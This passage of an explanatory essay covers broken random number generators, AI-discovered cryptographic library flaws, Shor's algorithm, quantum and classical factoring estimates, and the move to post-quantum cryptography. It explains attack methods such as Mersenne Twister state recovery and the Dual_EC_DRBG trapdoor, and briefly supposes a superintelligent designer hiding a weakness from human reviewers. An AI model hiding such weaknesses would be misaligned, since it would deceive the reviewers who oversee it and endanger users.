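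*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains the mechanism. The generator keeps a pool of internal data that starts as all zeros. The function RAND_add takes a block of unpredictable bytes, normally from the operating system, and mixes the block and its length into the pool. After the change, it mixed in only the length. A program that had collected 32 random bytes added only the number 32 to its pool, as did every other copy of that program.

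The process number, which Linux assigns to each running program, was almost the only input that still varied. OpenSSL adds this number to the pool whenever a program asks for random bytes, so that two copies of a program do not get the same output. By default Linux has about 32,768 process numbers, or 2^15. Everything else in the pool depended on the type of machine and on the program's sequence of requests, which anyone could work out from its code. The seed therefore held at most about 15 bits of uncertainty for a given program on a given type of machine.

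The rest of the generator still stretched those 15 bits into output that looked as irregular as before, so a statistical test on a single key would have found nothing wrong. But trying every seed, which would take trillions of years for a 128-bit seed, was now easy. An attacker could run the key-making program once for each process number and store every public key with its private key. If a server then used a public key on the list, the attacker could look up the private one. Yilek and colleagues put the time to make such a list at hours to days.

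Their list had to cover three types of machine, because each stores the process number differently in memory. It also had to cover three ways OpenSSL's command-line tools could behave, depending on the software version and on whether a file of saved random data was present. (The same fault meant that the file's contents no longer mattered.) These combinations gave 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys for each key length. Debian's count is 98,301 because it leaves out the file conditions and process number 0.

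Using a longer key did not reduce this weakness. About 93% of the certificates in the survey by Yilek and colleagues carried 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a public-key scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. Cryptographers usually estimate that factoring a number of that size takes around 2^80 steps. An attacker could find a key from an affected machine in 2^15 trials, or about 2^18 without knowing the machine's type and setup. An 8,192-bit key from the same machine was just as weak, because it came from the same small set of seeds.

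The fault also exposed some keys that people had made elsewhere. DSA, a scheme for digital signatures, needs a fresh secret number for every signature, and anyone who learns one of those numbers can compute the private key. Debian therefore told users to treat any DSA key they had used on an affected machine as compromised.

Some secrets on affected machines were harder to recover. A busy web server requests random bytes from its generator at every connection, and each request changes the generator's pool. An attacker who had not watched every connection since the server started would soon lose track of the sequence of requests, and Yilek and colleagues judged that predicting the output would quickly become infeasible. Even an attacker who had watched every connection would have needed considerable work to predict it.

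The faulty code was public for about 20 months. Weimer (2008), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 1571-1] New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced the fault on 13 May 2008 and credited Luciano Bello with finding it. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account by someone who had noticed the fault nearly a year earlier but did not report it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008) that flaws in random number generators are very easy to create by accident and very hard to discover.

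### The Mersenne Twister

Some generators are predictable even with a perfect seed because their designers did not intend them for cryptography. Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published the Mersenne Twister in 1998 for simulations, which need speed and evenly distributed values. It became the default generator in several programming languages, including Python. Its output repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 steps, and its internal state consists of 624 words of 32 bits, which is far longer than a 128-bit seed. Yet anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can predict all the others.

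The generator makes each new word from three older ones, using only shifts, fixed masks and XOR, the operation that gives 1 when two bits differ. Before releasing a word it scrambles the bits in four steps of the same kind. The last step takes a word y and outputs

z = y ⊕ (y >> 18),

where ⊕ is XOR and >> 18 moves every bit 18 places to the right, filling the gap with zeros. The top 18 bits of z are therefore simply the top 18 bits of y. The other 14 bits of z are the low 14 bits of y XORed with the top 14 bits of y, which the attacker has just read off. XORing those again recovers the rest of y. The other three steps come undone in a similar way, so every output reveals one complete word of the state. After 624 outputs the attacker has all 624 words and can run the generator forward.

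Every step of the generator is linear, so each output bit is the XOR of a fixed set of state bits. The outputs give 19,968 linear equations in 19,968 unknowns, which split into 624 systems of 32 equations that a computer solves instantly. Hiding most of the output only delays the attack. If a player in matching pennies chose heads or tails using just the top bit of each number, an opponent would need to see about 20,000 moves and solve one large system, which takes a laptop minutes.

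A player who filled the whole state with coin flips would be safe for the first 19,937 of those moves, because every sequence of that length would be almost equally likely. But programs often fill the state from a 32-bit seed, and an opponent who has seen a few dozen moves can then try every seed.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two points

Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator meant for cryptography, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard for random number generation in 2006. The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point Q by a number n means adding n copies of Q together, which a computer can do quickly even when n has 256 bits. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find n from Q and nQ. On the smallest curve in the standard, the best known method takes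 about 2^128 steps.

The standard specified two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new secret, s′. It then multiplies Q by s′, drops the top 16 bits of the result's horizontal coordinate and outputs the remaining 240. In the next round it computes s′P, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret.

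Because both points lie on the same curve, some number e satisfies P = eQ. Suppose someone knows e and sees one output. That person tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them give the coordinate of a real point on the curve, and one of these points is R = s′Q. Multiplying it by e gives

eR = e(s′Q) = s′(eQ) = s′P,

and the horizontal coordinate of s′P is the generator's next secret. The attacker can discard the wrong candidates by predicting the next output from each and comparing. So a few dozen bytes of output and some tens of thousands of multiplications reveal everything the generator will produce until it receives new random data.

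Whoever chose the points could have known e, by picking P or Q as a multiple of the other. NIST's document gave no account of their origin that ruled this out. The Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had worked to weaken this standard. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows e, but the trapdoor was still a practical danger. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, where someone had replaced their point Q with a different one.

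A designer can avoid suspicion by deriving both points from a public text through a hash function, so that nobody can choose how they are related. Without such a procedure, outsiders have to trust the designer. Anyone who did not hold e had to compute it from P and Q to predict the output, so an ordinary hardness assumption still protected users against them. The attack took little computation only for someone who knew e, and even a superintelligence could not have computed e from the two points without a better algorithm or a quantum computer. Greater intelligence would help the designer more. Shumow and Ferguson found the danger about a year after publication because two unexplained constants were in plain sight, and a superintelligent designer might hide a similar weakness where human reviewers would not see it.

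### Transformers that learned to predict generators

In the cases so far, human attackers had worked out how the generator behaved. Two experiments in 2025 tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could find the pattern from examples alone. The targets were linear congruential and permuted congruential generators, which programmers use for simulations. These generators are not cryptographic and offer no guarantee of secrecy.

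A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before:

x′ = (ax + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and then tested them on sequences with values of a and c that had not appeared in training. With the same modulus m in training and testing, a network with two layers reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. The number of outputs it had to see first grew roughly as the fourth root of m.

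With moduli that were new to the network, the researchers succeeded only up to 2^16, counting at least 60% accuracy as success. Networks with fewer than three layers failed at this version of the task. As the moduli grew, training also worked with fewer learning rates.

Tao and colleagues also examined how the networks made their predictions. When m is a power of two and the generator has its longest possible cycle, the lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. To predict a number, the network looked back by the largest power of two that fit in the sequence so far, copied the low bits from there and computed the high bits from the simplified sequence that remained, so its accuracy jumped at the 2nd position, the 4th, the 8th and each later power of two.

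This is a real weakness of the generator, but algebra exploits it much better. Suppose the sequence is 1, 8, 11 with m = 16. The successive differences are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. That makes a = 5, because 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 3. Then c = 8 − 5 × 1 = 3, and the next number is 5 × 11 + 3 = 58, which leaves 10. If the cycle is full-length and the modulus is a known power of two, three outputs are enough for a modulus of any size, whereas the network needed more outputs as the modulus grew.

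Permuted congruential generators hide this structure. They run the same rule but keep the result hidden and output only a scrambled part of it. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies one type most closely. This type XORs the two halves of the hidden number, keeps the lower half and rotates its bits by an amount that the top few bits determine. For a modulus m from 2^14 to 2^22, the paper's networks passed 90% accuracy after about ½√m outputs, which is 128 outputs at 2^16 and 1,024 at 2^22. In a related test, the network was given only the top bit of each 16-bit number from a plain linear congruential generator, and by the 256th position it predicted the next bit correctly 95% of the time.

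| Generator | Modulus at test time | Largest modulus | Accuracy | Growth in outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential | same as in training | 2^32 | 100% | about m^0.25 |
| Linear congruential | new | 2^16 | 60% | m^0.24 to m^0.33 |
| Permuted congruential | same as in training | 2^22 | over 90% | about ½ m^0.5 |

With a modulus of 2^20, a network trained from scratch was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Training succeeded only when Tao and Barkeshli started with a network that had already learned a smaller modulus, and it worked better still when they mixed in some sequences from the smaller modulus.

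NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, defaults to a permuted generator with m = 2^128. If the ½√m rule held that far, which nobody has tested, a network would need 2^63 outputs, or about 74 billion gigabytes. Tao and Barkeshli describe a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and two colleagues that recovers the same generator's hidden state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack assumes, as is usual, that the opponent knows the generator's multiplier and scrambling rule, which the networks had to infer.

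*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that suitable transformers can run the Mersenne Twister algorithm. Anyone can run a generator whose state they know, but predicting one from its output is a separate problem.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They show that a small network can discover hidden arithmetic without anyone explaining it, at sizes an ordinary computer could search exhaustively. A superintelligent cryptanalyst would presumably derive attacks as Bouillaguet and his colleagues did, but no such attack is known against a sound cryptographic generator.

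### Faults that an AI found in cryptographic libraries

Language models that read code match more closely the worry that an attacker could bypass the mathematics. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a new model from the AI company Anthropic and called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The model found vulnerabilities in operating systems, web applications and cryptography libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic did not release it to the public.

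Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) attributes the faults in the libraries to programmers who implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. One fault was in Botan, a library that programs use to check certificates, the signed files that tie a website's name to its public key. Botan keeps a store of certificates it already trusts. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* describes a function that was supposed to check whether a certificate was in this store. The function reported that it was if the store held any certificate with the same name and key identifier, without comparing the two certificates.

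Anyone can copy a name and an identifier, so an attacker could write a certificate with a trusted name and the attacker's own public key, and Botan would accept it as a known certificate. The attacker did not have to forge a signature, factor a number or guess a seed. Anthropic lists the severity as high, but Claude assigned that rating. The fault is listed in two public vulnerability catalogues. Anthropic notes on its disclosure page that, for some of the other faults Claude models have found, maintainers shipped a fix without publishing an advisory.

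These findings support part of the claim that a stronger reasoner would bypass the mathematics. Attackers take the easiest route, and exploiting a missing comparison or a 15-bit seed takes far less effort than any known attack on a sound cipher. Language models can also look for such faults in libraries that no human expert has time to study. The Debian and Botan cases make it very likely that a superintelligence could break into some systems.

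These failures are much weaker evidence that a superintelligent cryptanalyst could predict one careful person's choices. The attacker would need a fault in the particular system that person uses and some access to that system. Someone who flips coins for a seed and runs a short, well-studied program exposes very little code. A stronger reasoner could look for mathematical weaknesses as well as faults in the system, since Mythos Preview went on to find mathematical weaknesses within months.

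### Closing the gaps

Defenders can fix a bad seed much more easily than a broken hardness assumption. Restoring the missing lines in Debian's OpenSSL increased the number of possible seeds from 2^15 to far more than any attacker could try, however intelligent. But defenders have to find such faults before an attacker does.

Testing a single generator's output doesn't reveal a bad seed, because good stretching makes the output look random anyway. Engineers can instead test the physical noise source before its bits reach the generator, for example by raising an alarm if the source repeats one value too many times. This would also have missed Debian's fault, since the source worked but the program discarded its bits. Comparing keys from many machines would have caught it, because properly seeded keys should never repeat. With 32,768 equally likely seeds, there is an even chance that two of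 about 213 keys will be identical, if the keys have the same length and come from machines with the same setup.

Formal verification goes further by proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program or protocol meets a precise specification. If a specification had required the generator's pool to depend on the seed bytes, the proof would have failed as soon as Debian's maintainer removed the line. Formal verification has traditionally been slow and expensive, but AI may change that. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Google researchers used their company's AI to prove the security of the protocol behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

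Verifying an implementation proves only that it meets its specification. A verified implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG would still contain the standard's trapdoor, and a verified Mersenne Twister would be as predictable as an unverified one. Proofs of security also assume that certain problems are hard and that the seed is random.

The seed has to come from something physical. Many processors contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits, and operating systems combine these with other sources, such as the exact timing of events in the machine. If a computer XORs several independent strings, the result is perfectly random as long as one of them is, even if an attacker knows all the others. A user who distrusts the hardware can add 256 coin flips to the mixture, which takes about 20 minutes at five seconds a flip.

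Defenders can also use AI to find faults. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to large companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before others had comparable tools. Anthropic expects such review to make cryptography stronger in the long run. For now, though, AI finds faults faster than people can check them, and according to Anthropic's disclosure page, independent human review limits how many the company can report.

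Repairs can take even longer. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily, starting four days after Debian's announcement, and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start, 30% still were almost six months later. Besides installing the corrected software, each owner had to make a new key and usually obtain a new certificate. Some certificate authorities kept certifying weak keys. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a 2013 count, five years after the announcement, that found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 remote-login servers, or 0.34% of those using RSA keys.

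Replacing a key protects only later connections. If a connection to an affected server in 2007 used the simplest RSA mode of web encryption, anyone who recorded it can still look up the server's private key in the list and read the traffic.

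## RSA and the quantum computer

Debian's faulty generator exposed RSA keys without anyone factoring a number. A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers that protect RSA keys, so it would expose even keys made from perfect seeds. Peter Shor published the factoring method in 1994, but nobody has yet built a machine that can run it on numbers as large as those in RSA keys.

### Two uses for a number that is hard to factor

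Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. A user picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product N with an exponent e, and keeps secret a second exponent d such that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone can encrypt a number m by computing m^e mod N, and raising the result to the power d mod N gives m back. If p = 3 and q = 11, then N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20, so e = 3 and d = 7 work. The message 2 becomes 2³ = 8, and 8⁷ = 2,097,152 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. An eavesdropper who factors 33 can compute d as easily as the owner did. According to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*, each prime in a standard RSA-2048 key has about 1,024 bits, and N has about 617 decimal digits.

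A pseudorandom generator's security can depend on the same problem. In the 1980s, Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub described a generator that repeatedly squares a number modulo N = pq, where p and q are primes that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The user picks a secret starting number, squares it modulo N, outputs the lowest bit of the result, and then repeats these steps with that result. With N = 33 and a secret start of 2, the successive values are 4, 16, 25, 31 and then 4 again, so the output is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. With a 2,048-bit N, the cycle is normally far too long for anyone to see it repeat.

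Unlike generators built from AES, Blum–Blum–Shub has a proof that ties it to a famous problem. Predicting its output is at least as hard as factoring its modulus N, up to a polynomial factor. The proof depends on square roots modulo N. For example, 2, 13, 20 and 31 all have the square 4 modulo 33, and subtracting 2 from 13 gives 11, a factor of 33. In general, if x² and y² leave the same remainder when divided by N, then N divides (x − y)(x + y). Unless N divides x − y or x + y, the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is a prime factor of N.

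A program that can guess the bit that came before a run of the generator's output can be used to factor N. (By Yao's theorem, any test that distinguishes the output from coin flips yields such a program.) To factor N, one picks a random u, computes u² mod N, runs the generator forward from there and gives the program the bits. The program then guesses the lowest bit of one of the square roots of u². Werner Alexi, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Claus Schnorr showed how to assemble the whole root from many such guesses about related numbers, even if each is only slightly better than a coin toss. Since u² has four square roots and doesn't reveal which one was picked, half the time the assembled root is neither u nor −u, and combining it with u gives the factors.

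If factoring becomes easy, the proof no longer guarantees that the generator's bits are unpredictable, but it does not show that they become predictable. What an opponent can predict then depends on what it sees. In an encryption scheme by Manuel Blum and Shafi Goldwasser, the sender XORs the message with the generator's bits and also sends the last squared value. The receiver, who knows p and q, can take square roots from that value back to the start. Anyone who factors N can do the same and read the message. An opponent who sees only the single bits would first have to recover one full value from them, and knowing the factors does not by itself make that possible.

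### How Shor's algorithm factors 15

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. Take N = 15 and pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, say a = 7. The powers of 7 leave the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1 on division by 15, and then the same four again, so the period r is 4. This means that 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400 is a multiple of 15. Because r is even, that number splits into two parts:

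7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50.

The product 48 × 50 is divisible by 15, but neither 48 nor 50 is, so each of them must share a factor greater than 1 with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

Some choices of a fail. With a = 14, the period is 2 and the second part is 14 + 1 = 15, which doesn't help factor N. When N is the product of two different odd primes, at least half of the choices work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

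The quantum computer finds r. A qubit, its basic unit of memory, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A register of 8 qubits can therefore hold a combination of all the numbers from 0 to 255, each with a weight called an amplitude. Measuring the register yields one of these numbers, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

The machine starts with equal amplitudes for all 256 exponents x and computes 7^x mod 15 into a second register, which links each exponent to its remainder. If it then measures the second register and gets 4, only the 64 exponents that give 4 remain in the first register, namely 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. The spacing between them, 4, is the period, but measuring the first register now would return only one of them at random, and a fresh run would probably produce a different remainder.

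The quantum Fourier transform brings out the spacing. It gives each number j from 0 to 255 a new amplitude, proportional to

Σ exp(2πi · j(2 + 4k)/256), summed over k = 0, 1, ..., 63.

Each term is an arrow of length 1, turned j/64 of a full circle from the one before. If j is 0, 64, 128 or 192, the arrows all point the same way and add up. For every other j they spread evenly around the circle and cancel. The starting exponent 2 only rotates all the arrows together, so the remainder the machine measured earlier makes no difference.

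A measurement now gives 0, 64, 128 or 192 with equal probability. A result of 64 gives the fraction 64/256 = 1/4, and 192 gives 3/4, so in both cases the denominator is the period. A result of 128 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but 7² leaves a remainder of 4, not 1. A result of 0 gives no information about the period. After a result of 0 or 128, the user runs the machine again. For larger N, the period rarely divides the size of the register exactly, so the likely results are close to the ideal ones, and a classical method called continued fractions recovers the period.

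An ordinary computer can quickly do every step of Shor's factoring algorithm except finding the period. It computes greatest common divisors with Euclid's algorithm and large powers modulo N by repeated squaring. But for a 2,048-bit N, the period typically has hundreds of digits, and no known classical method finds it in polynomial time.

The quantum computer's advantage comes from the cancelling arrows, which cancel only because the remainders repeat at regular intervals. The machine does compute all 256 powers together, but without the Fourier transform it would return only one of them, which a laptop could have worked out. Popular accounts often omit the cancellation and say that the computer tries all the answers at once.

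### Which generators have a hidden period

The elliptic curves from the previous section also contain a period. Suppose an attacker knows the points Q and R = nQ and wants to find n. The function f(x, y) = xQ + yR stays the same when x rises by n and y falls by 1, because the extra n copies of Q make up for the missing R. A version of Shor's algorithm finds this two-dimensional period, which reveals n. The security of many web connections and all Bitcoin signatures depends on n being hard to find.

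Shor's algorithm would also break Dual_EC_DRBG. Someone with a large quantum computer could use it to compute the generator's possible trapdoor, the number e, from the two published points and then predict the output. This would break the generator completely, even if the seed were perfectly random.

Shor's algorithm does not work against most generators. Any generator with a finite memory eventually repeats its output, as the Mersenne Twister does, but the algorithm cannot use that kind of cycle. The quantum computer has to compute the repeating function for all inputs together, so the attacker must be able to compute it for any input. Anyone can do this for 7^x mod 15, because 7 and 15 are public, but computing a generator's later output requires the seed, which is secret.

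An attacker can compute the generator's output for any possible seed. But nobody knows of a regular pattern in how the output of an AES-based generator, for example, depends on its seed. A quantum computer can still attack such a generator with Grover's search, a general method that speeds up exhaustive search but leaves it exponential.

Factoring was therefore an unusual target, and its weakness had been known since the eighteenth century, when Leonhard Euler proved that powers repeat modulo N. Before Shor, nobody had an efficient way to find the period. A generator could likewise contain a regularity that no one has learned to exploit, so the absence of a known period is evidence of safety but does not prove it.

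### What the attack would cost

Today's qubits make too many errors for this algorithm. If one operation in 1,000 fails, a billion operations will produce about a million errors. Engineers therefore plan to spread each logical qubit, the reliable unit the algorithm needs, over many physical qubits and correct errors throughout the computation. Resource estimates include the numbers of logical qubits, physical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these gates take up much of the run time.

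*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that doing so would take 20 million physical qubits. The estimate assumes superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each able to interact only with its neighbours. It also assumes that one gate in 1,000 fails, a round of error checks takes a microsecond, and the control system reacts in 10 microseconds.

Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same assumptions and estimated a run time of less than a week. Most of the reduction in qubits came from better arithmetic. Earlier designs stored the running product of powers in a register as long as N, and people widely assumed they had to. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to compute the product's remainders modulo thousands of small primes,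 which takes little memory, and combine them into an approximation without storing the whole product. Period finding tolerates a small error, so the approximation is good enough.

Their version needed slightly more than half as many logical qubits as N has bits, but it used about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney cut that gate count by a factor of more than 100, packed idle qubits more densely, and used a less resource-intensive way to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume.

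Two results in March 2026 concerned 256-bit elliptic curves, which are easier targets than RSA because their numbers are much shorter. Google's researchers found two circuits for adding points on a curve, the operation that Shor's algorithm repeats in this attack. One uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Google kept the circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that circuits of this size exist without seeing them. The proof does not cover a physical machine that could run them. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson doubted that secrecy would help much, since other groups would look for a small circuit once they knew that one existed.

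The second result came from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the company Oratomic. Their design uses atoms that lasers hold and move, so distant qubits can interact and error correction needs fewer of them. According to Aaronson, about 25,000 physical qubits might be enough to break Bitcoin's signatures, whereas the best estimates a year earlier were in the millions. A commenter on his post wrote that the attack would take about 10 days if a round of error checks takes a millisecond, and that nobody had shown this speed at scale. The paper's title mentions as few as 10,000 qubits. The same commenter, citing a discussion on another site, wrote that the most compact version of the attack on RSA-2048 would take about 117 years.

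Other estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen too. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), a paper on circuits like Gidney's, cites a design called Pinnacle that needs 100,000 physical qubits. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated that the task would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that suppress bit flips, one of the two main types of error, in hardware. The French company Alice & Bob, which develops them, led the work. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that the figure assumes a qubit can go 100 years without a bit flip. The company has reached 44 minutes, about a millionth of that, but if bit flips were about an hour apart, the estimate would rise only to about 45,000 qubits.

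| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Assumed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 0.1% gate errors, 1-microsecond checks |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | The same |
| Caltech and Oratomic, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 25,000 | about 10 days, according to a commenter | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond checks |
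| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, 100 years between bit flips |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 900, but they describe different machines, and the machine in the last row would need components that do not exist. The fall from 20 million to under a million is a fairer measure of progress in the method, because both estimates assume the same hardware.

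AI began to contribute to these reductions in 2026. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang et al., 23 November 2026) describes a search in which a large language model redesigned Gidney's arithmetic. Gidney's circuit handles about 20,000 small primes one at a time, with a separate table lookup for each. The largest saving came from sharing each lookup among up to 24 primes. The new circuits also use shorter registers, which have around a one in 10 billion chance of overflowing. Random simulation would be very unlikely to catch such a rare error, so the researchers bounded its probability mathematically.

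Li and colleagues' main circuit needs 0.978 billion Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits. They put Gidney's at 6.4 billion gates and 1,435 logical qubits, so the new circuit uses fewer gates but more qubits. Its product of qubits and gates, a single measure of the resources required, is 70% below the best that Gidney's design can reach. The attack would still need a large error-corrected quantum computer, and it assumes the same underlying algorithm.

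AI agents also took part in a public contest to improve on Google's elliptic-curve circuits. Over about two months, more than 100 people reduced the number of qubits times gates for a point addition from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). This is about half of Google's figure, although the two figures use different accounting rules. *Bitcoin ve Ethereum için kritik kuantum riski değişti* reports that the agents did much of the programming, testing and small improvements, while people chose the directions and made the larger design changes. The paper on the contest does not separate the agents' contributions from those of the people.

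### The machines that exist

In April 2026 Aaronson said that the best programmable machines, from Quantinuum, Google, QuEra and others, had hundreds of qubits. Their two-qubit gates work about 99.9% of the time, and they can run circuits with thousands of gates, while the attack on RSA-2048 needs about a billion gates. Caltech has held 6,100 atoms in a single array, but UA.News notes that the array is not a computer ready for such a calculation.

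The largest number factored with Shor's algorithm is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA. The commenter on Aaronson's post objected that even this factorisation required knowing the answer in advance. Aaronson disagrees with sceptics who take the figure as a sign that the threat is remote. He thinks it is the wrong thing to measure, because no factorisation will be impressive until error correction works, after which the numbers could grow quickly. He compares demanding a slightly larger factorisation to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. Error rates and the overhead of error correction are better indicators. He sees steady progress on both and would not rule out a code-breaking machine within three or four years.

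### Classical factoring in 2026

Ordinary computers have also factored larger numbers, but by spending more computation more cheaply on a known method. The general number field sieve, the best classical algorithm for numbers of this kind, looks for an x and a y whose squares leave the same remainder modulo N. It then takes a greatest common divisor, as in the proof for Blum–Blum–Shub. Shor's algorithm relies on the same step, since 7² leaves 4 modulo 15, and 4 and 1 have the same square there. The sieve has no period to guide it, so it collects billions of small equations and solves a huge linear system to find a combination that makes both sides squares. For large N, its running time is roughly

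exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This is subexponential, which is why RSA needs far longer keys than symmetric ciphers.

In 2020 a French and American team used the sieve to factor RSA-250, a challenge number of 829 bits. The computation took 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. AI coding agents helped him move the existing software, CADO-NFS, to graphics processors (GPUs). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the computation used about 4,900 GPU-days at an estimated cost of $414,000. Lu estimates that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what it had in earlier public work.

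Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, went further on 19 September with RSA-896, which he calls "a RSA challenge number I factored with Claude" (Weis 2026). *RSA-896* gives the two factors, which anyone can check by multiplication. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, Claude helped adapt CADO-NFS to GPUs, and the computation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 of them, using about 30 GPU-years in total. Weis said that the work did not significantly speed up the algorithm or endanger RSA-2048.

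According to the formula for the sieve, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Scaling up from Weis's computation, it would take about a trillion GPU-years, or around a million years on a million such GPUs. A 1,024-bit key, the older kind Weis warned about, would be only about 30 times harder than RSA-896 and would take roughly five months on 2,048 GPUs if the later stages scaled as well.

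Researchers also found new classical attacks in 2026, but no faster way to factor a single large key. A team from the University of California San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, forged RSA signatures without factoring N. The attacker must first get the key's owner, or a device that holds the key, to apply the private exponent to a great many numbers the attacker chooses. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack takes about 2^65 operations for a 1,024-bit key, compared with 2^80 for factoring it. For a 2,048-bit key, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports a drop from 2^112 operations to 2^90. Common signature schemes add fixed formatting to a message before signing, which prevents the attacker from choosing the numbers this way. The team wrote its code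 without AI.

In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers at the same two institutions, weakened that defence for 1,024-bit keys. They showed that the formatting gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the block that the owner signs. They also found a better way to factor many keys of the same length together, which cut the average work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

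At the end of November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time classical method for factoring. No one has published such a method, and *Is RSA broken?* still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December. Even a real polynomial-time method might be too slow to use, like Impagliazzo's n^100 algorithm. IlSoftware.it calculates that a method taking n^10 steps would need about 41 million years to break RSA-2048 on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second. Nobody has proved that classical factoring is hard, so a superintelligence might find a much faster method and break RSA without a quantum computer.

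### Replacing RSA

Shor published his attack decades before any machine could run it, which gave defenders an unusually long warning, but they have responded slowly. In June 2026, the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memo setting deadlines for federal agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should resist quantum attacks. The main replacements are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

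For their most important systems, agencies must replace the methods that set up shared keys by the end of 2030 and those for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk. The memo calls for moving the remaining systems by 2035. The move is slow partly because many applications and devices come with their own cryptographic code, so an organisation has to update each one separately. Google's target is 2029.

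Key exchange comes first because an opponent can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a large enough quantum computer exists. A forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the old scheme. If agencies meet the last deadline, the US government will have replaced RSA 41 years after Shor showed how to break it.

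## The attacks on SIKE and HAWK

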